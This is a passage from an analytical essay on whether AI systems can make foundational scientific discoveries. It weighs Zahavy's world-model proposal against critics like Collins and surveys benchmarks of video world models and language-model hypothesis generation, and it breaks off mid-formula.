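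General relativity only partly fits this history, because no failed experiment prompted Einstein's search. He still relied on earlier observations and experiments, including the measurements of light and electricity behind special relativity, but a language model can read about those results too.

### Whether practice in a simulator counts

Taken literally, Silver and Sutton's definition of experience can include practice inside a simulator. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program. They would also let an agent searching for a stronger material take its reward from a materials simulator.

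A simulator whose rules are correct by definition differs importantly from one that has learned to approximate something else. An agent playing simulated Go is playing the real game, and a valid formal proof is valid wherever the agent found it. Genie, however, generates only a likeness of a physical object such as a ball. SIMA 2 in Genie 3 and Dreamer 4 in its learned Minecraft gain experience in the sense that they act and observe the results, but those results are predicted by the world model.

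Silver and Sutton do want agents to have world models. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* likewise quotes Sutton as calling for "world models and planning". The model they have in mind belongs to an agent that goes on acting in the world. If *M* is the model, *s*ₜ the present state and *a*ₜ the action, the agent can compare the prediction with the state it actually reaches:

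error = *s*ₜ₊₁ − *M*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The agent uses the error to correct *M*, then plans with the improved version. If it acts only in the simulator, *M* produces *s*ₜ₊₁, so the error is zero however wrong *M* may be about the world.

Silver and Sutton warn in their essay that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". This warning would also apply to a finished version of Genie that no longer learns from what happens outside it. They would probably accept using such a model for short-term planning, but not for years of scientific research. They note that earlier agents mastered many simulated tasks but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Zahavy does not say whether his synthetic laboratory would keep learning from real observations. If it did, much of this disagreement would disappear.

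### Collins on communities and new language

Collins raises a different objection, which a connection to the real world would not resolve. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that frontier science depends on a community whose members invent language for problems nobody foresaw. His example of what machines miss is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what to look for in them.

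Collins thinks computers can make real discoveries in closed spaces, such as games, clean data and work with models, where somebody has already settled what the objects are and what counts as a result. He calls sciences that come close to this condition "hypernormal". His example is molecular biology, where researchers agree on the entities and mainly lack the time to explore all the combinations. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology by a system of 950 Claude agents. This impressive result is in the field where Collins expects machines to succeed.

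He locates human intelligence in groups. No individual controls how English changes, and people learn it by living among those who speak it. Physicists learn their specialty the same way, within a smaller group that has its own language. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, had already used this idea of groups within groups to explain why ChatGPT presented fabrications as fluently as facts.

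*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how belonging to a scientific field helps researchers judge which work to take seriously. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who rejected the standard design of their detectors. One of them found it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognized a style of attack on relativity that their field had stopped taking seriously. Physicists acquire this judgment largely through conversations that language models have no access to. One respondent acknowledged the risk of overlooking "an unknown Einstein".

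Another of their examples is a type of carbon dioxide laser that worked only if the wire between a heavy capacitor and the upper electrode was short. Builders who followed the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, often without knowing why it mattered. Written accounts explained only later that a long wire has too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current.

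A good simulator might have helped with the laser, since physicists already understood inductance. It would not have helped anyone decide whether to take the professor's paper seriously. That depends on what other physicists know, trust and are willing to argue about, which a simulator of falling balls does not model. Even a perfect simulator would not help, because it could give an AI no more than a real laboratory would, and an AI alone in a real laboratory would still have no colleagues. Collins's objection therefore applies to automated experiments as much as to Zahavy's imagined ones.

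The evidence for this view is uneven. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up language models to prioritize fringe papers on gravitational waves and on a constant of atomic physics, and found the models' answers easy to sway. But a model may follow such a setup and favor fringe papers even if it can judge their quality. Evans's study offers better support, since its language models did worst in fields with competing approaches and changing theories. Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to reason better over time mainly because people have written more for them to draw on. This no longer seems tenable, since a model found the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture before anyone had written it down.

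Einstein is a difficult case for Collins too, because he thought of the equivalence principle without new words or a community's agreement. Collins and Thorne allow for this by saying that a new idea can come from individual brilliance, chance or even craziness, but becomes science only after experts have argued over it. They do not explain why a machine could not supply the idea and leave the arguing to people. They even imagine a language model that learns by listening to a group of physicists, although they think it would first need something like a general education in physics.

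### Forming a hypothesis and confirming it

Zahavy can answer much of this objection by distinguishing between forming a hypothesis and confirming it, as philosophers of science have long done. He writes that Einstein arrived at his premises "independent of immediate external verification". The simulator is meant to help scientists form hypotheses, and real experiments would still be needed to confirm them.

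One of Einstein's own predictions shows how far apart the two can be. In the accelerating cabin, let light of frequency *ν* travel from the floor to the ceiling, a height *h*. The journey takes about *h*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and in that time the cabin gains a speed of *ah*/*c*. The ceiling is now moving away from the light, which therefore arrives with a slightly lower frequency:

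Δ*ν*/*ν* ≈ −*ah*/*c*²

If the equivalence principle is true, the same must happen in a cabin standing on the Earth, with *g* in place of *a*. Einstein drew this conclusion in 1907. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka confirmed it in 1960 in a tower at Harvard, where the shift was about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ over 22.5 meters. A simulation could not have replaced their measurement, because it would have returned whatever shift its model of light implied.

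The reply is fair, and it means that Zahavy can accept the need for real experiments. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the developers of two AI systems for research, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, already want closer links to automated laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

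But the reply does not fully address evaluation, because some of it happens before any test. Einstein worked on his principle for eight years, and he must have had some reason to prefer it to other ideas. A machine that produced thousands of candidate principles would need such a reason even more, since nobody could run an experiment on each one.

Zahavy and these critics agree that a theory must eventually be tested against real observations, and that a system which only imitates text is not enough. They disagree about what should guide a system while its idea is still untested. Zahavy relies on imagined physical experience, and Sutton on an explicit goal. Silver and Sutton together would add a model of the world that is continually corrected by real observations, while Collins trusts the judgment of people who have spent years arguing with one another.

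## Whether learned world models can reveal unknown physics

Zahavy argues that Newton's theory left almost no error for a language model to learn from. World models face the same difficulty, because developers train them to predict recordings. In its simplest form, training a model *M* means reducing the average of

[*x*ₜ₊₁ − *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]²

where *x*ₜ₊₁ is the next recorded frame and *a*ₜ an action. Suppose *M* has learned one law while the world follows another, and the two laws differ by *δ* in what they predict for a pixel. The wrong law then costs *M* only *δ*² in extra error. A difference of a thousandth adds a millionth, so there is almost nothing to gain by correcting it.

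World models trained on video have an advantage over models trained on text, because a camera records whatever happens in front of it, including effects of undiscovered laws that a writer might not notice. Films made in 1907, before general relativity was formulated, recorded a world that already obeyed it. Whether a model could have learned anything about the theory from them depends on how large its effects were in the footage.

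### The elevator in numbers

In a cabin three meters wide and three meters high, a ball released 1.5 meters above the floor lands after √(2 × 1.5 / 9.8) ≈ 0.55 seconds, at 5.4 meters per second relative to the floor. These values are the same whether the cabin stands on the Earth or accelerates through deep space at 9.8 m/s². At 24 frames per second, a video of the fall takes up 13 frames and looks the same in both cases.

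Newton's mechanics already said so. Corollary VI to the laws of motion, in the *Principia* of 1687, states that if equal accelerations in the same direction act on a group of bodies, the bodies go on moving among themselves as they would have done without them. Let two bodies have masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, and let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the other forces on them, such as the push of a spring. Gravity adds *g* to the acceleration of each, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

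d²(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t*² = *F*₁/*m*₁ − *F*₂/*m*₂

The corollary lets an astronomer approximate the orbits of Jupiter's moons by ignoring the Sun, even though Jupiter and its moons are all falling towards it together. It also covers any motion of balls, springs and pendulums in the two cabins. Einstein extended it from the motion of bodies to all of physics, including light.

Light crosses the cabin in 3 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds, or 10 nanoseconds. In that time the floor of the accelerating cabin gains on the beam by

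½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ meters

which is less than a third of the width of a proton. If a 720-line video shows the cabin from floor to ceiling, each pixel covers about four millimeters. To shift the beam by one pixel, the cabin would have to accelerate more than eight trillion times as strongly as gravity does at the Earth's surface. A generator that let light fall and one that did not would produce the same video and have the same training error. No amount of ordinary footage could teach a model which of them is right.

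Zahavy has a good reply to this, which is that the simulation only has to suggest the principle, and the rest can be deduced from it. Einstein concluded that light must fall without having seen it do so. In 1911 he used the principle to calculate that the Sun should deflect starlight passing close to its edge by 0.83 arcseconds, less than a four-thousandth of a degree. (The finished theory gives about twice that, because space is curved as well.) Zahavy lists the bending of light among the thought experiment's predictions.

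The reply solves the proposal's pixel problem but leaves the simulator a small role. Any scene of falling objects fits Newton's Corollary VI, published in 1687, as well as it fits Einstein's principle. An AI that watched a million such scenes would have excellent evidence for the corollary, but it would still have to make the jump of guessing that light behaves the same way.

### Models that predict orbits without gravity

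More ambitiously, researchers could look inside a learned model for a physical law that nobody has written down. To predict millions of recordings well, a network might have to represent the causes of what it predicts, and such a law could be among them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a law that everybody knows. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newtonian gravity and turned the positions into ten million sequences, each describing a different solar system. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. It did so very well on solar systems it had never encountered, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

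The researchers then trained the same network a little further, this time to give the force on each planet. A model that already represented gravity should have needed only a few examples. Its forces were poor, even for our own solar system. To find out what rule it was following, they applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance:

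*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always produced legal moves. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The network had kept about as much information about the position as it needed to produce legal moves.

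Zahavy cites this paper as a warning that inductive systems can fit the data and miss the underlying structure. The warning also applies to the world models he proposes, since they are inductive systems too. The experiment used coordinates rather than video and included no actions, so it does not show that Genie would fail in the same way. But it does show that accurate prediction need not produce a law.

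It also shows how easily a training set can lose an anomaly. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps across 100 astronomical units, so one step covers about two million kilometers. The part of Mercury's drift that Newton's theory could not explain moves the planet's closest point to the Sun by roughly ten thousand kilometers in a century. If they had trained the network on real planets at this resolution, rounding would have erased the only known sign of a problem with Newton's theory.

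### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that the failure resulted partly from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. That setup divided the coordinates into steps, which turned neighboring positions into unrelated symbols, and the network only partly learned which symbols stood for neighboring positions. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their networks predicted simulated orbits well, but what the networks represented depended on how much of the past they could use.

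Given a hundred past positions, a network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is Kepler's way of predicting a planet's path, by fitting a curve and continuing it. Given only two past positions, the network encoded the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse less well.

The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short interval Δ*t*,

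**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³ × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the Sun's pull. A network given only two positions cannot fit a whole ellipse, so it has to calculate the pull.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find laws inside a trained network, because a fairly general restriction, that the future depends only on the immediate past, was enough to make Newton's force appear there. But the researchers limited that past to two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs two. They found the force because they searched the network for it, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. The network also did not produce an equation.

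The networks with the longer memory made better predictions, a less obvious result that matters more for Zahavy's proposal. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of network by prediction error would have kept Kepler's ellipses and discarded Newton's force. The training signal can therefore be worse than no signal at all, since here it favored the description that physicists regard as less fundamental.

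Researchers have had more success when they build in more physics. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and co-authors recovered Newton's law of gravity from data on real orbits. Their network already included Newton's second and third laws of motion, so it started with much of the theory.

### Tests on passive video

Video generators have to work out positions and speeds from pictures. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment on how far these models' knowledge extends. It used videos made with Box2D, a program that moves simple shapes according to Newtonian mechanics. In the simplest videos, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. A model received the first three frames and had to generate the rest.

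When the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training videos, the largest model in the main comparison had an average velocity error of 0.012. Nearly all of this error came from measuring speeds from images, which gave an error of 0.010 even on the original videos. For balls outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error for such balls. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with three million.

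Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example. For instance, after training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model might make a slow ball turn around with no force acting on it. This violates the law of inertia, one of the simplest laws of physics.

The models were much better at new combinations. In a second set of videos, several objects fell and collided, and the researchers varied how many combinations of objects appeared in training. With six combinations, 67% of the test videos looked physically wrong. With sixty combinations and ten times as many videos, 10% did. This distinction helps in judging Zahavy's proposal. A video model might well get a cabin with a cut cable right because it combines familiar things, but nothing in the recordings shows light falling.

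Kang's models were small, and commercial generators have since been trained on far more video. Physics-IQ, a benchmark built largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests such generators against real events. For it, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 small experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras, producing 396 videos. A model gets the beginning of a video, or in most cases a single frame from it, and generates the next five seconds.

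The score depends mainly on whether things move in the right places at the right times. One component divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where at least one does. If each video has movement in 100 places and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or a third. Two real recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, so the researchers scaled the total to give such a pair 100 points.

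The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. A language model asked to pick the generated video from a pair was right only 55.6% of the time with Sora's videos, barely better than guessing. Part of Sora's low score came from cuts to another camera angle, which are weak evidence about its grasp of physics. Other failures involved physics more clearly. In a scene where a burning match goes into a glass of water, the video generator Runway Gen 3 added a candle and showed the match lighting it.

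Those models date from 2024. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that more than half of its samples needed correction. Some text prompts were ambiguous or wrong, and some recordings contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. On the corrected version, the best of six newer models, Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8. A single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 scored 40.6, even though it used the old prompts. By April 2026, Sora 2 scored only 26.5 with improved prompts, and the researchers do not explain the decline.

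The scoring formula also changed, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 29.5. On the original scoring, the best model working from a single frame scored 22.8 in 2024. The highest regular result among the newer models was 35.4, and the October run of Sora 2 reached 42.8. So video models are getting better at everyday physics, but they still scored far below a second take of the same experiment.

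A text prompt makes such results harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene, or because the prompt mentioned falling. Rädsch and colleagues try to write prompts that describe the setup without giving away the outcome.

All the video results so far concern passive prediction. Zahavy could accept them all, since he already denies that Veo models gravity. Motamed and colleagues leave open whether a model needs to interact with the world to understand it, but they are optimistic that predicting frames could lead to much better physics. A survey, *World Models* (2026), also treats this as an open question and concludes that current generators capture regularities, such as objects falling, without enforcing physical laws.

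### Tests with actions

Tests of interactive models are newer and more relevant to the proposal, because an AI that cuts an elevator cable needs to know the physical consequence. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks rarely tested whether a user's action had the specific physical consequence it should.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six interactive models with Unity, a program that game developers use to simulate and draw three-dimensional scenes. One of the six was the version of Project Genie that preceded Genie 4. The researchers gave Unity and each model the same starting picture and equivalent actions. Software then estimated the positions and speeds of objects in the generated video, and the researchers compared these estimates with Unity's record.

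In Genie's video of billiards, momentum and kinetic energy were wrong by an average of 26.8% of their peak values. The same measurement applied to Unity's video gave an error of 4.9%, so most of the error came from Genie rather than the measurement. In a driving scene, Genie's error was 25.7%. The car turned as instructed but finished more than nine meters from where it should have been.

Another scene tested a chain of causes in which a rolling ball hits a beam, the beam topples, and a row of dominoes falls. Genie's videos showed the individual stages fairly convincingly, and an AI judge answered 90% of the questions about single stages correctly. But only 3 of 15 Genie videos preserved the whole chain, compared with 13 of 15 from Unity. In a sunlit scene, the directions of sunlight implied by different objects' shadows differed by an average of 66 degrees.

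Unity only approximates the real world, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. None of their nine scenes is a simple drop, which is probably easier to simulate than billiards. Still, a 25% error is very large for this purpose. Newton's pendulums were accurate to one part in a thousand. If a simulator's balls fell with errors anywhere near 25%, an AI could not establish that lead and wood fall at the same rate, so it would have no coincidence to explain.

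*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, not including Genie, against recordings of robot arms and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Each model received the first picture and the exact movements, and had to predict the video. The researchers deliberately included failures, which made up about 40% of the attempts in the recordings that people made or controlled. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model shows it picking the fruit up.

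GE-Sim 2.0 was the strongest model on the robot for which the researchers had collected special training data. Over full two-minute episodes, it scored 73.5 out of 100 for keeping the arm and objects in the right places but only 60.3 for getting the outcomes right. Accuracy also fell with time. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 overall for the first thirty seconds but 26.6 for whole episodes.

The imaginary grasp is a worse error for a scientist than random noise, because an AI could average out noise by repeating the experiment. If the simulator tends to turn failures into successes, repetition only makes a false hypothesis look better confirmed. A world model is most likely to make this error where its training videos nearly always end the same way, and new physics would consist of exactly the cases that should end differently.

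| Test | Material | Does the model receive actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Coordinates of simulated planets | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Video of simulated shapes | No |
| Motamed and colleagues; Rädsch and colleagues | Video of real experiments | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Video compared with Unity | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues | Video of real robots and hands | Yes |

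These inaccuracies may well shrink, given how quickly the models have improved. Perfect accuracy on everyday scenes would make Zahavy's simulated elevator reliable, but it would not settle how light behaves inside, because the training recordings would still contain no visible trace of the answer.

### Simulators with written laws

If accuracy is the problem, an AI could use an ordinary physics engine such as Box2D or Unity. A programmer writes the laws in advance, and the computer calculates what follows from them. The cabin, the cable and the ball behave correctly to many decimal places, and nothing changes shape when it is out of view. *World Models* suggests combining a video model for the appearance with an engine for the physics.

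An engine that applies known laws can still produce surprising results. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam reported a computer simulation, programmed by Mary Tsingou, of a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly among all the ways the chain could vibrate. Instead, most of it eventually returned to the form of vibration it had started in. This result helped open up a new branch of physics, but it was an unknown consequence of known laws. The simulation could not have shown that those laws were wrong, because it only applied them.

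A simulator whose laws an agent can change looks more promising. Suppose that a programmer adds two dials to the elevator. The first, *η*, makes the gravitational mass of lead differ from its inertial mass:

*m*g/*m*ᵢ = 1 + *η*

With *η* at 0.1, the lead ball in the cabin on the Earth is ten centimeters ahead of the wooden ball when the wooden ball has fallen one meter. In the accelerating cabin, they still fall together. By varying *η*, the agent would find that the balls behave the same way in both cabins only at *η* = 0. It would learn that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is a special case among many possible worlds, which would give it a reason to find the equality odd.

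The second dial, *β*, controls how strongly light falls under gravity, from zero in the physics of 1907 to one if light falls as a ball does. To make the effect visible, the programmer could slow light to ten meters per second. A beam would then take 0.3 seconds to cross the accelerating cabin and arrive 44 centimeters lower than it started. In the cabin on the Earth, it would drop by *β* times that amount. An agent looking for settings that make the cabins indistinguishable would choose *β* = 1, and so predict that gravity bends light without any measurement of light.

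This comes closer to Einstein's reasoning than anything a video generator does, and it needs no error signal. However, the programmer has done much of the inventing, by considering that light might fall and by giving the agent the goal of making the cabins indistinguishable. A different goal, such as keeping the laws as close as possible to those of 1907, would have left *β* at zero. The agent could go further if it could write new laws instead of adjusting parameters, but then the important work would happen in whatever writes the laws, while the simulator would show their consequences.

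### What would count as a discovery

A test based on general relativity would be hard to interpret, because internet videos very probably include animations of Einstein's elevator that show the beam of light bending. A world model trained on those videos might reproduce the answer. A test set in an invented universe would be easier to interpret.

A programmer could write the laws of such a universe so that a hidden principle connects two kinds of phenomena, then record only scenes in which the principle shows up as an unexplained coincidence. A world model would learn only from these recordings. An AI agent would experiment inside the model, write down a principle in a form that others can use, and derive from it an effect that appears nowhere in the recordings. The programmer could then run the hidden laws to see whether the effect occurs.

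If the agent succeeded, the researchers would still have to show that the world model had helped. They would have to give the same agent the same recordings without the world model, and also an ordinary physics engine with only the known laws. If it did equally well under these conditions, its success would be due to the agent rather than the world model. They would also have to count every principle the agent proposed, since an agent that proposes a thousand is likely to hit on the right one eventually. And they could not let anyone who knew the answer tell the agent where to look, as Liu and colleagues did when they searched their networks for force.

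Suppose the coincidence reflects a deeper principle in only half of the invented universes. The recordings look the same in both kinds of universe, and no error signal distinguishes them, so no agent can tell which kind it is in. An agent that always trusts the coincidence will be wrong half the time, however clever it is. A fair test therefore cannot require the agent to be right at the first attempt. It should check whether the agent proposes the principle and names an observation that would decide whether the principle holds. Einstein did both in 1911, when he urged astronomers to look for the bending of starlight without knowing whether they would find it.

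In the most convincing case, an AI would use a world model to arrive at a principle that no physicist had proposed and predict an effect that nobody had measured. A laboratory would then find the effect, and a comparable AI without the world model would have failed to predict it.

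## Whether language models can form new hypotheses without a world model

If language models can already form new hypotheses without a world model, Zahavy's proposal loses its main justification. Since January 2026, other researchers have tested language models on small artificial discovery tasks, asked scientists to rate the models' hypotheses, and trained models on old texts to see whether they would rediscover modern physics. AI systems have also proved or refuted several famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science.

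### Giving up the obvious answer

Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato devised the most precise of these tests. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, they check whether a model can abandon its usual answer when given requirements that rule it out.

Their smallest problem describes a signal pipeline with three stages, called NARV, QUILB and SORM. NARV and SORM have one state each, and the model has to work out the states of QUILB. A step called *dax* leads from NARV into QUILB, *rell* leads from QUILB to SORM, and *fen* rearranges the states within QUILB. The steps obey three rules:

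*dax* then *fen* = *dax*

*fen* then *rell* = *rell*

*fen* then *fen* = no change

The obvious answer is that QUILB has a single state and *fen* does nothing. Shi and his co-authors then add that *fen* must change something, and that QUILB has at most three states. Let *p* be the state that *dax* leads to. By the first rule, *fen* leaves *p* unchanged, so it must move some other state, *q*. Applying *fen* twice brings *q* back, so *fen* must swap *q* with a third state, *r*. QUILB therefore consists of *p*, *q* and *r*, and no signal from NARV reaches *q* or *r*. A random pick from the 25 designs that obey the rules and have up to four states would have a 3 in 25 chance of being right.

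The researchers gave fourteen models 259 problems of this kind, including longer chains in which a random guess had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Without the extra requirements, these three gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials, which confirms it was their default. With the requirements, they found the correct answer in 159 of 162 main trials. They also passed all 54 control trials, in which different requirements made the obvious answer correct.

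The fourteen models together returned the excluded answer only once in 13,300 attempts, but many of their other answers were wrong or unfinished. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without writing out their reasoning first, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. The successful models all reasoned in text, without using a simulator.

However, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the requirements and the form of the answer. An ordinary program that tries every design takes about two seconds on the smaller chains. In a real discovery, the hard part would be suspecting that *fen* does something even though the one-state design fits every observation. To set a comparable test for 1907, researchers would tell a model that gravity and acceleration must be indistinguishable, then ask it for a theory that meets this requirement. Zahavy already concedes that a language model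 could plausibly do that. The results show that language models can leave their default answer, but his main claim is about where the requirements come from.

### Looking for hidden rules

InAbHyD, a benchmark that Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov introduced in 2025, leaves more of this work to the model. Each question gives an incomplete description of an invented world, along with observations that the description does not explain. Suppose that lorps and zindles are both kinds of vump, that Ada is a lorp and Ben a zindle, and that both are shy. "All lorps are shy" and "all zindles are shy" would together explain this, but "all vumps are shy" explains it with one rule. Sun and Saparov found that language models could form such hypotheses in simple worlds but struggled in complicated ones, especially with finding the simplest hypothesis.

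InAbHyD favors simple answers, which makes it almost the opposite of the pipeline test, where the simplest answer is wrong by design. Einstein's situation partly resembled both tests, because the equivalence principle replaced a coincidence with one rule but for several years led to a more complicated theory than Newton's.

Neither test lets the model experiment. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026), Menaged, Lior and colleagues had language models investigate a hidden automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters and accepts or rejects it. For example, one such machine accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s. It needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads an *a*, so it accepts *abba* and rejects *ab*. The language model isn't given the rule, but it can test whether the hidden machine accepts a particular string, or propose a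 complete machine and find out whether it is the right one.

This is discovery by intervention without any sensory input. Current models sometimes succeeded, but their performance dropped sharply as the automata grew. Models trained to reason did much better than the others, but Menaged and colleagues found that they still planned their questions badly, failed to combine the answers and constructed faulty hypotheses. Classic algorithms were more reliable and needed fewer questions. The best known, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, keeps a table of the answers so far and asks more questions until the table describes a consistent machine.

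A lack of sensory grounding cannot be what makes the task hard, because Angluin's algorithm solves it without sensory input. Zahavy could take these failures as support for his diagnosis, but the language models mostly needed better bookkeeping, which video of physical events would not have given them. The algorithm has a large advantage over a theorist, though, because the form of the answer, a finite automaton, is fixed in advance.

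### Hypotheses for working scientists

There is no such guarantee in real science. The largest test in that setting is a study by Evans and colleagues, in which 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from information in the scientists' own papers. A language model first extracted the puzzle and the factual background from each paper, and the researchers discarded any extract with a sentence too close to the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models used the remaining extracts to propose explanations. The scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. The average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field.

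Models trained to reason proposed a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, whose ideas closely resembled one another. But every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Evans and colleagues suspect this is because journals publish few null results, so the training text contains few of them.

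This weakness matters for Zahavy's case study because the equivalence principle is a claim of no difference between the local effects of gravity and acceleration. A model that rarely proposes such claims would be less likely to propose this one. The cause would be a bias in its training text, which developers could try to correct with different text. The evidence is indirect, however, because the papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, where many null hypotheses concern whether a treatment or a social factor has an effect.

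The puzzles also came from the scientists, who had already decided what needed explaining, so the study does not show whether the models would have noticed those puzzles on their own.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the potential impact of AI agents' ideas from the citations of similar existing papers. The agents' ideas scored 0.387 on average, compared with 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same earlier work. The difference was statistically significant in all twelve fields except mathematics. The measure is a weak guide, since its rank correlation with the actual citations of human papers is only 0.155. It would also be unreliable for a revolutionary idea, which might have no similar papers.

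Experiments are a clearer test of individual ideas. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on the company's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write in *The Socratic PAUSE* that Zahavy's limit remains in dispute partly because laboratories have confirmed some of Co-Scientist's predictions.

In one widely reported case, Co-Scientist suggested that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from a variety of viruses. A group at Imperial College London led by José Penadés had already found this in experiments it had not yet published. The match was impressive, but the group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA use viral tails, so the hypothesis was a smaller step from published work.

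Co-Scientist's hypotheses are abductions in the ordinary sense, and the system reached them through text. This refutes the claim in Zahavy's abstract if "novel explanatory hypotheses" includes everyday scientific explanations. It does not refute the narrower claim about founding assumptions, because scientists had chosen the question about bacteria and the answer used mechanisms that biologists already knew. The confirmed predictions were also a selection, so they do not show how often the system is right.

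### AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist

Zahavy discusses two other discovery systems at the end of his paper. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist proposes machine learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. He says it recombines existing concepts to improve measured scores but lacks the grounding needed to invent axioms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones. He says AlphaEvolve "excels at optimization within a fixed framework" but "relies on a gradient".

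The last phrase is wrong if taken literally, because AlphaEvolve needs only a score that ranks the programs and does not have to calculate a slope. The objection still holds, since somebody has to decide what counts as a better program. Gangloff similarly points out that in mathematics, AlphaEvolve looks for a set, a sequence or a construction, and the problem statement already specifies which.

Later results from these systems mostly fit Zahavy's description. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them, improved on several, and in some cases turned answers for particular sizes into a general formula. Those generalizations go beyond tuning a number, but people had still chosen the problems and written the evaluators. A second version of the AI Scientist produced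 a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop in 2025. The paper reported that a method for helping neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked as hoped. Language models seldom propose null results of this kind, but the system was working with existing methods and concepts.

The two systems are less useful as evidence about language models in general. AlphaEvolve needs a score because its designers built it around one. A language model that reasons through a problem can work without a score at every step, as AI systems have done in mathematics.

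### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Science and Technology Daily, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the result a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing mathematical literature. Mullainathan is not inclined to overrate AI systems, since he helped show that a model can predict orbits without learning gravity.

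In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that any algorithm needs at least

2^(*cn*)

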